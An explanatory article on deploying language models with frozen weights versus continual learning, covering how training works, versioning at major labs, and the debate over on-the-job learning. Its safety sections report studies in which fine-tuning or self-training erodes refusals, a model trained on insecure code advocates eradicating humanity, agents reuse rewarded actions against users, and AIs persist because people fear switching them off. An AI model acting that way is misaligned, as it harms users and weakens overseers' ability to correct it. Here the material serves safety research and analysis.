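# Frozen weights or continual learning: what it costs to deploy AI that does not learn in use

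## What it means to deploy a model with frozen weights

A machine-learning model has frozen weights when the numbers that determine its behaviour stay the same for as long as a given version is in use. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as far as their makers disclose. A developer trains the model, fixes its weights, tests it and deploys it. Conversations with users do not change the weights of that version.

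The alternative is continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from a sequence of experiences without being retrained from scratch. A new employee learns this way from the first week. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest. Others prefer to keep deployed weights fixed, mainly because safety test results for one set of weights may not hold once the weights change.

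### Weights, training and use

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the model uses in this calculation. Nobody writes them by hand, and hardly any of them has a meaning that a person could identify by looking at it. If enough of them change, the model gives a different answer to the same question.

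Training sets their values. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight slightly that way. With θ for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step of training is:

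θ (new) = θ (old) − η × ∇L(θ old)

The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this step over a very large amount of text, and then the developer usually trains the model further to make it useful and well behaved. Anthropic says it followed this order for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, with pretraining on large and varied datasets followed by more training. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which changes θ to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward might come from human ratings or from a check that a piece of code runs.

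Answering a question does not change the model's weights. The model computes probabilities from the weights and the text so far, software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. No step computes the gradient ∇L or writes a new value into the weights θ. A user who types "well done" adds two words to the text, but, as Transformer notes, such praise does not change the weights. Engineers could add a step that updates them, so leaving it out is a product design choice.

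In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was stored in one static file, which tens of thousands of identical servers loaded, and that nothing altered it after loading. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the reply on his blog. Users could still get different answers to the same question because the software commonly picks each token with some randomness, so varying answers are poor evidence that the weights have changed.

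A frozen model can still get better at a task during a conversation. If it is given three examples of a house style, the next piece it writes will probably follow that style. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts as long as the examples stay in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model with a context window of up to 1,050,000 tokens.

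### The usual sequence, and the alternative

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments. The developer freezes the model by picking one checkpoint and training it no further. Evaluators inside the company, and sometimes at a government institute, then test that checkpoint for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the developer deploys the same checkpoint to users. Some months later, the developer gathers feedback and repeats the sequence with a successor. Users' experience can therefore change only the weights of a later version, which is tested before it is deployed.

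The essay contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns while it works. Its makers train, evaluate and deploy it, but its weights continue to change whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion or types a correction. No point marks where one version ends and the next begins. After six months, the programmers are using weights that nobody evaluated before release.

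Real systems can fall between the two extremes. A developer could update the weights after every message, every night, every week or twice a year, and the arithmetic would be much the same. How often the weights change matters less to the distinction between frozen weights and continual learning than what happens between the experience and the update. Usually somebody trains a new checkpoint away from the users, tests it and decides to release it, but nobody takes these steps with CodeBot.

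### A correction on Monday

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant on Monday for a function that records when a customer placed an order. The assistant writes one that saves the time in the office's local time zone. The programmer objects that the company keeps all its records in UTC, the world's reference time. The assistant rewrites the function and uses UTC for the rest of the session, because the correction is in its context window.

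On Tuesday the programmer opens a new session and asks for a function that records refunds. The result depends on how the vendor built the product.

If the assistant has no memory, its weights are the same as before Monday's correction and its context window contains no record of it, so it is likely to use local time again. It might still avoid the mistake by reading existing code that uses UTC.

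With written notes, the assistant or the programmer adds the line "store all times in UTC" to a project file on Monday. On Tuesday the software copies that file into the context window before the first request, and the assistant writes the refund function correctly. This is external memory, meaning notes or records that are kept outside the model and returned to its context later. The model's weights do not change. Anyone can read, correct or delete the note, and deleting it brings the old habit back. The method depends on somebody having noted the right thing and on the software finding it at the right time. A feel for what this team's reviewers consider readable code is also much harder to write down than a rule about time zones.

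With updated weights, a training program has turned the correction into a training example overnight and adjusted the weights. On Tuesday the assistant uses UTC without a reminder in its context. The change may also carry over to cases that nobody mentioned, such as log files, which is a large part of the appeal of updating weights. But it may also carry over to a project where local time was correct. Training on one example rarely works this neatly. A small update may have no visible effect, while a large one may damage earlier abilities by overwriting the weights they depend on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

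A lesson stored in the weights is also harder to undo. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an operator can delete a harmful document from a store of notes, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one learned pattern from the weights. The vendor could go back to Monday's checkpoint, but would lose everything else the model had learned since.

### Four things that can change in a deployed product

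In the example so far, a lesson can end up in two places, the weights and the notes. Commercial products have four such places, and people who argue about whether an AI system "changes" are often thinking of different ones.

| What changes | How it could fix the time-zone error | Whom it affects | Do any weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Training shifts the model's own numbers | Every customer who uses that model | Yes |
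| Adapter, a small set of added weights | Training adjusts only the added weights and leaves the base model alone | The customer or task that the adapter serves | Yes, the added ones |
| External memory | A line in a project file | Anyone whose session loads the file | No |
| Surrounding software or instructions | The vendor tells the assistant to ask about time zones, or adds a program that flags local times | Everyone who uses the product | No |

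Changes in the last two rows are frequent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had let one of ChatGPT's models draw more actively on a user's earlier chats, saved files and connected Gmail account, which is external memory on a large scale. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company changed the surrounding instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant, rewriting its system prompt, the standing text that precedes each conversation, to make the model more conversational. That same month OpenAI shortened the time that a related model spends reasoning before it answers. It reduced one of the settings by accident and restored it in early February. A user could well have noticed each of these changes and concluded that the model was different, although none of them requires new weights.

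Researchers have broadened what they mean by continual learning. In their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that classical work assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights hold what the system has learned, and that updates use the kind of step shown above. Their scheme leaves open when learning happens, where its results accumulate and how updates work. They count memory, libraries of reusable skills and rules of interaction as places where ability can accumulate. By that definition, an assistant with a good notes file is a continual learner even though its weights never change. The Gradient Flow newsletter's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses a similarly broad definition. This is a reasonable way to describe what a product can do, but it makes the question "does this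 system learn?" nearly useless unless the answer specifies whether the learning is stored in text or in weights.

"Frozen" is also ambiguous. Under a *strict freeze*, neither the base weights nor any adapter weights change once the system is in service, so a user's correction can survive only as text or as a change to the software. Under a *freeze between versions*, the weights stay fixed while a version is in use, but the developer may train a replacement, including on records of how people used the old version. A correction could then reach the new version's weights, if the developer collects it and it has any influence among millions of others. A strict freeze is much more restrictive, and companies that promise fixed weights have nearly always promised only a freeze between versions.

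### What the leading laboratories do

As of late 2026, no leading laboratory publicly describes a frontier model (one of the most capable available) whose weights change directly from live use. The Oxford essay took the same view in January 2026, and the legal and security publication Lawfare has also written that frontier models are not yet capable of continual learning. The companies' documentation is consistent with this, though some of it is much more explicit than the rest.

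Anthropic makes the plainest commitment, promising in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, the name a customer's software uses to call a model. Updated versions get new IDs. The promise also covers names without a date, such as claude-opus-5, which customers might otherwise assume point to the newest version. Anthropic can still change the software around the model, including the routing of requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content and the logic that picks tokens, and it warns that these changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly.

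OpenAI offers snapshots of GPT-6 Astra so customers can lock in one version and keep its behaviour consistent. Customers cannot fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. In describing the snapshots, OpenAI does not say whether live use can change their weights, but a model's behaviour could hardly stay consistent if it learned from its users.

ChatGPT follows looser rules. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 6 August, announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat under the same name, while the version behind its Work and Codex products stayed as it was, so one name covered two versions for a time. The release notes list several more such updates, each dated, which suggests separate releases rather than continuous drift. They also show that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because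 automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Using discrete checkpoints meant the company had an earlier version to return to.

Google makes a weaker commitment, telling developers that stable Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon, "usually don't change". It also says that names ending in "latest" switch to a new model at each release. Google does not specify whether "usually don't change" refers to the weights, or whether any Gemini model learns from live use.

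xAI undertakes not to update a release of Grok that carries a date in its name, while undated names move on to newer versions. It also warns customers that Grok knows nothing of events after its training data unless they switch on search tools; for Grok 4.7 the data end in May 2026. A model that absorbed its conversations into its weights would not need so flat a warning. Elon Musk did promise something faster in February 2026. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, he announced weekly improvements to Grok on the basis of use and feedback. Weekly releases would still be a freeze between versions, only a short one, and xAI's model documentation does not explain how feedback enters training.

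The closest public case is Composer, a model that a smaller company, Cursor, makes for its code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on live use. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and uses these to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times in a day. Whether Composer counts as a frontier model is arguable, because Cursor built recent versions by taking Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and training it further for programming.

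Composer's weights also stay fixed while a programmer is using a given version, though that version may last only an afternoon. A correction the programmer makes on Monday could help shape the weights used on Tuesday. But it would be pooled with the reactions of many other users, most of whom have nothing to do with one company's time zone rule, so the programmer would still be better off writing the rule in a file.

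## Why some people want deployed weights kept fixed

Cursor tests every new version of Composer before programmers get it, even on days when it makes several. Most of the case for fixed weights concerns what could go wrong when developers don't do this, as with the imaginary CodeBot. Test results may no longer apply to the model in use. New learning may undo its safety training. Copies that learn separately may become different from one another, and competition between them could then favour traits that nobody chose.

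### Test results go out of date

If a model's weights change in use, the evaluators' report becomes a less reliable guide to the model with each update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this decline to a half-life. Its essay illustrates how this might happen by following CodeBot through the six months after it passes its tests.

CodeBot's testers found that it could give only limited help with exploiting known software vulnerabilities. But some of its users are security researchers, and CodeBot learns exploitation techniques from discussing vulnerabilities with them. The essay calls this capability drift.

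Learning in use could also weaken a model's refusals. When CodeBot turns down a request, the user may reply that he is a security professional and needs the code for an authorised test. Often this is true. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, the model learns that people who push back usually have a good reason. After thousands of such exchanges, it gives way more readily to everyone, including people who are lying, even if no attacker planned this.

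In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) gives an example with higher stakes. An audit before release finds that a model can give little help with biological weapons, but a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then uses it in ways that gradually expand its abilities. Some developers try to prevent such abilities by removing dangerous material from the training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post, points out that a model that learns in use could pick up the same material after release. A malicious user could also supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

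Developers could keep testing a model as it learns, but the AI researcher Stephanie Chan sees two difficulties with this in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. Current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and a model that learns from everything it encounters may learn to pass the tests. The second problem seems manageable, because an evaluator could test a saved copy of the weights and then delete it, so that the live model is never exposed to the questions. Cost is the harder problem. Cursor can check a coding model for regressions every five hours, but an evaluation in which biologists probe a model with increasingly sophisticated requests probably can't be run that often.

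Still, test results become outdated gradually as a model's weights change. A model that has had one small update since testing probably has nearly the same abilities. The argument therefore supports limiting how much the weights may change before someone tests the model again. It supports a strict freeze only if nobody can tell when the weights have changed too much.

### Later learning can undo safety training

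Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so little training follows that could overwrite this behavior. Learning in use would come later and change the same weights. The Oxford essay notes that no barrier inside the model separates the weights that hold safety training from those that hold skills.

Experiments support this, at least in small models. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. Of 240 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% before this training and 33.5% after it, while Mistral-7B went from 52.1% to 68.7%. The figures after training are averages over all six possible orders of the tasks, and compliance rose in every order. The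 order made a large difference, with Llama ending anywhere between 19.6% and 52.1%. Developers can choose the order when they train a model themselves, but not when it learns from its users.

Training on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or advocated eradicating humanity.

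Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more systematically in November. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 narrow datasets chosen because they induce it, such as incorrect financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out any question from the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated:

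shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5, because it had moved halfway to the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, though the Qwen result may only mean that the adapter used for training worked poorly with that model's unusual architecture. Ministral also lost some general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence.

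For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly shifted. So the bad answers caused the misalignment, and a developer who vets the training data can avoid much of it. With live learning, nobody vets the data in that way. The LessWrong post compares a deployed model to people whose work changes them. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who work in sales often get better at manipulation.

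Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, came closer to this situation by studying models that train on material they generate themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model they examined was less safe after this self-training. When they ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined gradually. A separate agent that had learned to operate a computer lost its caution about phishing websites.

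The best reply is that developers can train against this kind of damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + mean squared difference between the new model's scores and the original model's scores

The scores are the raw numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. The researchers calculated the penalty on 500 saved examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Averaged over three of the task orders, Llama complied with 4.9% of harmful requests with the penalty and 38.3% without it, and it learned the three tasks about as well either way. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that the same technique worked best of several tested on three small models, even when the training data included harmful examples.

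Such a penalty preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths. With the penalty, Mistral still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, because the original Mistral had complied with about half. Training it directly on refusals cut this to 1.0%, but it then refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 13.0%. Nobody has shown that these methods keep working over months of live learning in a frontier model.

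Live updating could also make repairs faster. The LessWrong post suggests that if a deployed model misbehaves in a situation its makers did not foresee, they could retrain it at once, which may be more robust than adding a line to its instructions. It also suggests regular top-ups of character training, which teaches a model the values and manner its developer wants, but concedes that a method that works well for teaching skills might not work for teaching good behaviour. A developer that freezes weights between versions can also make repairs quickly. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its faulty o4-mini snapshot in less than a week. Quick repairs are therefore a better argument for frequent releases than for letting weights change untested.

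### Competition between systems that have grown apart

Suppose a hundred companies start with identical copies of an assistant, and each copy learns from the company that uses it. After a year the copies differ. Companies imitate the copies that seem to do best and drop the others.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will apply to AI systems. It requires individuals that vary, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to meet these conditions as companies and militaries compete. The traits that help a system spread may be bad for people. An assistant that only appears useful may sell well, and a system may outlast a more obedient rival because people depend on it too much to risk switching it off. Hendrycks mentions adaptation after release, perhaps thousands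 of times an hour without supervision, as one way untested behaviour could arise.

Learning in use would probably speed up such a process. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare selection among fixed variants with evolution in which successors inherit what their predecessors learned. Selection alone can be extremely slow if the best variant starts out rare. Inheriting effective learning speeds up adaptation, including adaptation towards the behaviour that a mistaken objective rewards.

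Freezing weights would prevent copies of a model from developing different weights during use, but many other sources of variation would remain. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, adapters and program code among the things that can persist and be passed on. Developers would also continue to release different frozen models, and customers would continue to choose between them. Researchers made a similar choice in Hendrycks's own historical example, when they abandoned transparent, rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue for neural networks that performed better and were harder to understand. That change did not require any program to learn after release.

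Critics also question whether selection has to end badly. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Farmers, for example, bred docile animals by selection. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even controlled breeding can fail, because breeders can judge an AI only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Their point about tests is fair, but it applies to frozen models too. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute that publicised their work, the three want complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such a rule would restrict copying but could still allow a model to learn.

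### Frozen models can drift through their notes

If an assistant keeps notes, its behaviour can change a lot while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software problems and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with its notes in the context window. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

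The researchers also gave seven leading models records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated those actions against the interests of the people they were meant to serve. For instance, a customer service agent might offer refunds nobody had asked for. They wrote these 40 cases by hand, so the figure shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also includes tests for this kind of drift.

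A test of a frozen model can therefore also go out of date if evaluators ran it without the notes that the model later accumulates over months. The LessWrong post describes another weakness of notes, which is that an agent could copy the files that define its personality and use them to start new agents without stealing any weights. Still, drift in notes is easier to find and reverse than drift in weights, if somebody reads the files.

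### What people actually propose

As of late 2026, no one appears to have formally proposed banning weight updates in deployed models. Many researchers rely on frozen weights without calling for a rule that requires them. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche observes that technical work on alignment, which tries to make models act as intended, often assumes frozen weights.

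The LessWrong post comes closest to calling for frozen weights. It expresses hope that companies will not publicly release agents with unbounded updates, meaning agents that could drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. It accepts bounded updates, especially in readable text. A companion post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, favours research that makes learning through text more attractive than learning through weights.

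The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests weaker measures, none of them fully developed:

- Drift limits would keep a model within some measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it strayed too far.
- Update logs would record what the model had learned in use, so that investigators could later trace a change in behaviour.
- Developers could separate stable parts of the model, which hold its safety training, from parts that learn.
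- Regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring.

Chan also favours protecting a stable core, and asks whether existing continual-learning methods could keep a model's central values unchanged while its other knowledge grows. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that an independent party verify and authorise each update, and that developers be able to trace and reverse it. Rana and Singh want developers to record how prompts, memories and adapters descend from earlier ones, and want to ban systems from deploying themselves unsupervised. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring and perhaps for rules on how developers let their models change, though he warns that monitoring each user's copy could invade privacy.

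Drift limits could provide much of the protection of a freeze while still allowing a model to learn, but they need a good measure of how far the model has changed. The Oxford essay expresses hope that researchers will learn to check directly whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Results from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado show why this may be difficult. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and took the average difference as a direction associated with refusing. They then measured how closely the direction in each retrained model matched the original, with 1 meaning no change.

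By this measure, Mistral drifted about as far after ordinary training on the three tasks (0.737) as it did when the training included refusals (0.718). Yet the first version complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the second with 1.0%. A limit based on behaviour would have distinguished them, but somebody would have to run the tests after each significant update, which brings back the problem of cost. Under a strict freeze the weights don't change, so nobody needs to measure their drift.

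## The argument that AI must learn on the job

An AI assistant with frozen weights is no better at a job after six months than on its first day, except for any notes it has kept, whereas a human assistant would have learned a great deal. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks this difference explains much of why large companies have not handed more of their work to AI. He made the case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

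### Patel's argument

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools out of language models for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text going in and text coming out, so they ought to suit a language model very well, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors, meanwhile, had become extremely good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what excited him. He reasons from this roughly as follows:

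1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Models lose most of this between sessions. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad. Once he has rewritten some of them its suggestions improve, but the next session starts from scratch.
3. Better instructions, notes and longer contexts do not make up for the loss.
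4. Models can therefore do many parts of a job passably without being able to hold the job.

To support the third claim, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. At the student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says no student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

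Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that existing methods would be enough to automate white-collar work within five years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected very rapid change after that, because copies of a model could pool what they had learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

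### How much of a job is local knowledge?

Six months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gave a better example than the saxophone. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way and next week there will be another small task specific to that lab. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these tasks.

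The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people are expensive to train too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and many employees in other fields lose their employer money for years. Nobody has invested anything comparable in teaching a model one job, so a hundred hours of tinkering is a poor test of what models could learn. He also suspects that Patel's work is unusually hard to automate, since most white-collar work depends much less on personal taste.

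Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's transcript and clip problems, and that an AI could run the training itself, but that no company had made this into an easy product. He added that on most useful tasks, something other than the lack of on-the-job learning was holding models back. In software, they could not yet match a person given three hours, usually because they managed long tasks badly or got confused.

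Patel seems right that local knowledge matters in many jobs, and the macrophage example shows why general training cannot supply all of it. But the objections weaken the claim that this requires continual learning in weights. If an AI could cheaply set up a small training run whenever a laboratory changed its slides, the laboratory could have a model adapted to its slides whose weights still stayed fixed between runs. The case for continual learning would then depend on how much it costs to teach a model each new thing, and neither side has good figures for that.

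### Can notes and long contexts replace it?

Patel's complaint about notes is based partly on his experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In a long session, the software condenses earlier work into a summary to save space. Patel found that it would then often undo an optimisation that had taken hard work, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected this to be worse outside programming, where less of the work exists as text.

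Mowshowitz has had the same annoying experience, but he suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as human programmers do. Similarly, if a model writes better essays after seeing a few rewritten paragraphs, he suggests that Patel save a set of them and load it at the start of every session. This seems a good reply, because the improvement Patel described took place in the context window, with the weights unchanged. Putting the same text back should restore most of it.

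Mowshowitz is less convincing on the saxophone analogy. He notes that a user can send in the same student, in exactly the same state, any number of times and with millions of words of notes. He is confident that he could eventually write a program that made a robot play almost perfectly. Even if he could, the skill would be in the program, and the student would still have learned nothing. An employer might not care about the difference where somebody can write such a program, but nobody knows how to write one for a video editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long.

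Longer context windows would help with some of this. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast set out the case against Patel's own view: if new employees take six months to become productive, perhaps those six months could fit in the context window. They do not fit yet. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words each working day takes in nearly four million words in six months, several times what GPT-6 Astra's window holds, without counting what else the person sees. The gap is small enough that a few years of engineering could close it, but a model that can hold six months of records may still not use them as well as a person who lived through those months.

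*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's overview, leaves two possibilities open. It may be enough for a model to write notes, retrieve them when needed and later have their contents trained into its weights. The main obstacles would then be practical, such as the expense of updating weights often or separately for each user. Or AI may need something closer to the brain, where several kinds of memory work together over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no clear boundary between the present conversation and everything before it.

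Another group expects the problem to shrink as developers release models more often. Patel interviewed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who work at smaller AI companies, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, written for a Chinese financial news site, that the three expect the interval between new models to fall from about three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. Frequent releases would help less with the biologist's slides, which are a tiny part of anyone's training data, than with lessons that many users share. She would still depend on notes or on a model trained for her laboratory.

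In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel repeated the saxophone argument and said that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people while it had to use text files to carry notes from one session to the next. He offered no new evidence, and the argument still depends on how many jobs resemble playing the saxophone.

### Is it a barrier to general intelligence?

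Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, according to Transformer. He emphasized a slightly different point, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases.

If Sutskever is right, unfreezing the weights would not be enough for models to learn on the job. A person can learn a rule from one correction, while a model may need hundreds of examples, and few workplaces produce that many examples of the same mistake. Greenblatt argues that models learn less than people do from each piece of feedback and are worse at judging whether their own work has gone well. He regards both weaknesses as differences of degree that are getting smaller. Freezing the weights loses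 little as long as models would learn little from experience anyway, but the loss grows as they become better learners.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a separate reason for wanting models that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep revising. The argument is strongest for skills, because search tools and notes can give a frozen model new facts, but skills are harder to look up.

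Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. Transformer quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", though he did not say what the evidence was. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that simply scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and that researchers were drawn to continual learning because it was so interesting. Mowshowitz thought that even models stuck at their 2025 level could transform the economy, because people would build their work around what the models could do.

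Patel answered some of this in December 2025 by pointing out that the laboratories were paying for practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be a waste if models were about to learn such skills on the job. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browser use, but not for the many skills specific to one company.

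He also rejected the idea that laboratories could first automate AI research and then leave the automated researchers to work out continual learning. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He expected early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought learning at a human level might take another five to ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, had argued the opposite in his reply to the June essay. He thought that once AI could outperform the best programmers, research would speed up so much that an advance that had seemed likely in 2032 would instead arrive in the year AI reached that level. Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028.

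### Inventing a new field

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim about a different ability. Patel's video editor needs on-the-job learning, which means picking up things that other people already know or could work out in a few weeks, such as a presenter's taste. Byrnes is mainly interested in open-ended discovery, in which people form concepts that nobody had before and then build further concepts on them. He says that a country of geniuses sealed off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He does not believe that a group of language models with frozen weights could do this, however long their context windows.

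Byrnes makes this argument with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer removes every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data. After training, the developer freezes the weights and puts several linear algebra textbooks in the context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks, or develop the subject further. The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who does not yet understand matrix multiplication. A human student gets over this by studying for weeks, during which her brain changes and difficult ideas become easy.

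A frozen model has to make sense of the textbook again for every token it writes. To produce a token, it passes the text through a fixed stack of L layers, each of which works on the output of the one below, so at most L steps of reasoning can build on one another before the model writes something down. Critics point out that the written tokens become part of the input, so over T tokens a model could chain together up to L × T steps. A clear explanation it wrote early on could also make everything later easier to understand. Byrnes replies that such an explanation is just more text, which the model must still understand within L steps.

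The argument identifies a real bottleneck but does not show how narrow it is. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to grasp what an eigenvector is from the best possible explanation, or whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes thinks language models do so well because their training data already contain nearly every concept people have written down. He does not conclude that they are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

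Several kinds of evidence would count against him:

- Somebody could run the linear algebra experiment and find that the model extends the subject. Nobody had done so when Byrnes proposed it.
- A cheaper test would use a game-playing program that improves with practice. Researchers would train a model on records of the program's games, but stop the records well before the program reached its best. They would then freeze the model and let it play. If it kept improving far beyond anything in the records, it would have learned how to learn. Byrnes has looked at several papers that report something similar and does not think any of them shows this.
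- In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests asking how fast an AI trained only on data up to 1700 could work out general relativity. Success would refute Byrnes if the weights stayed fixed throughout.
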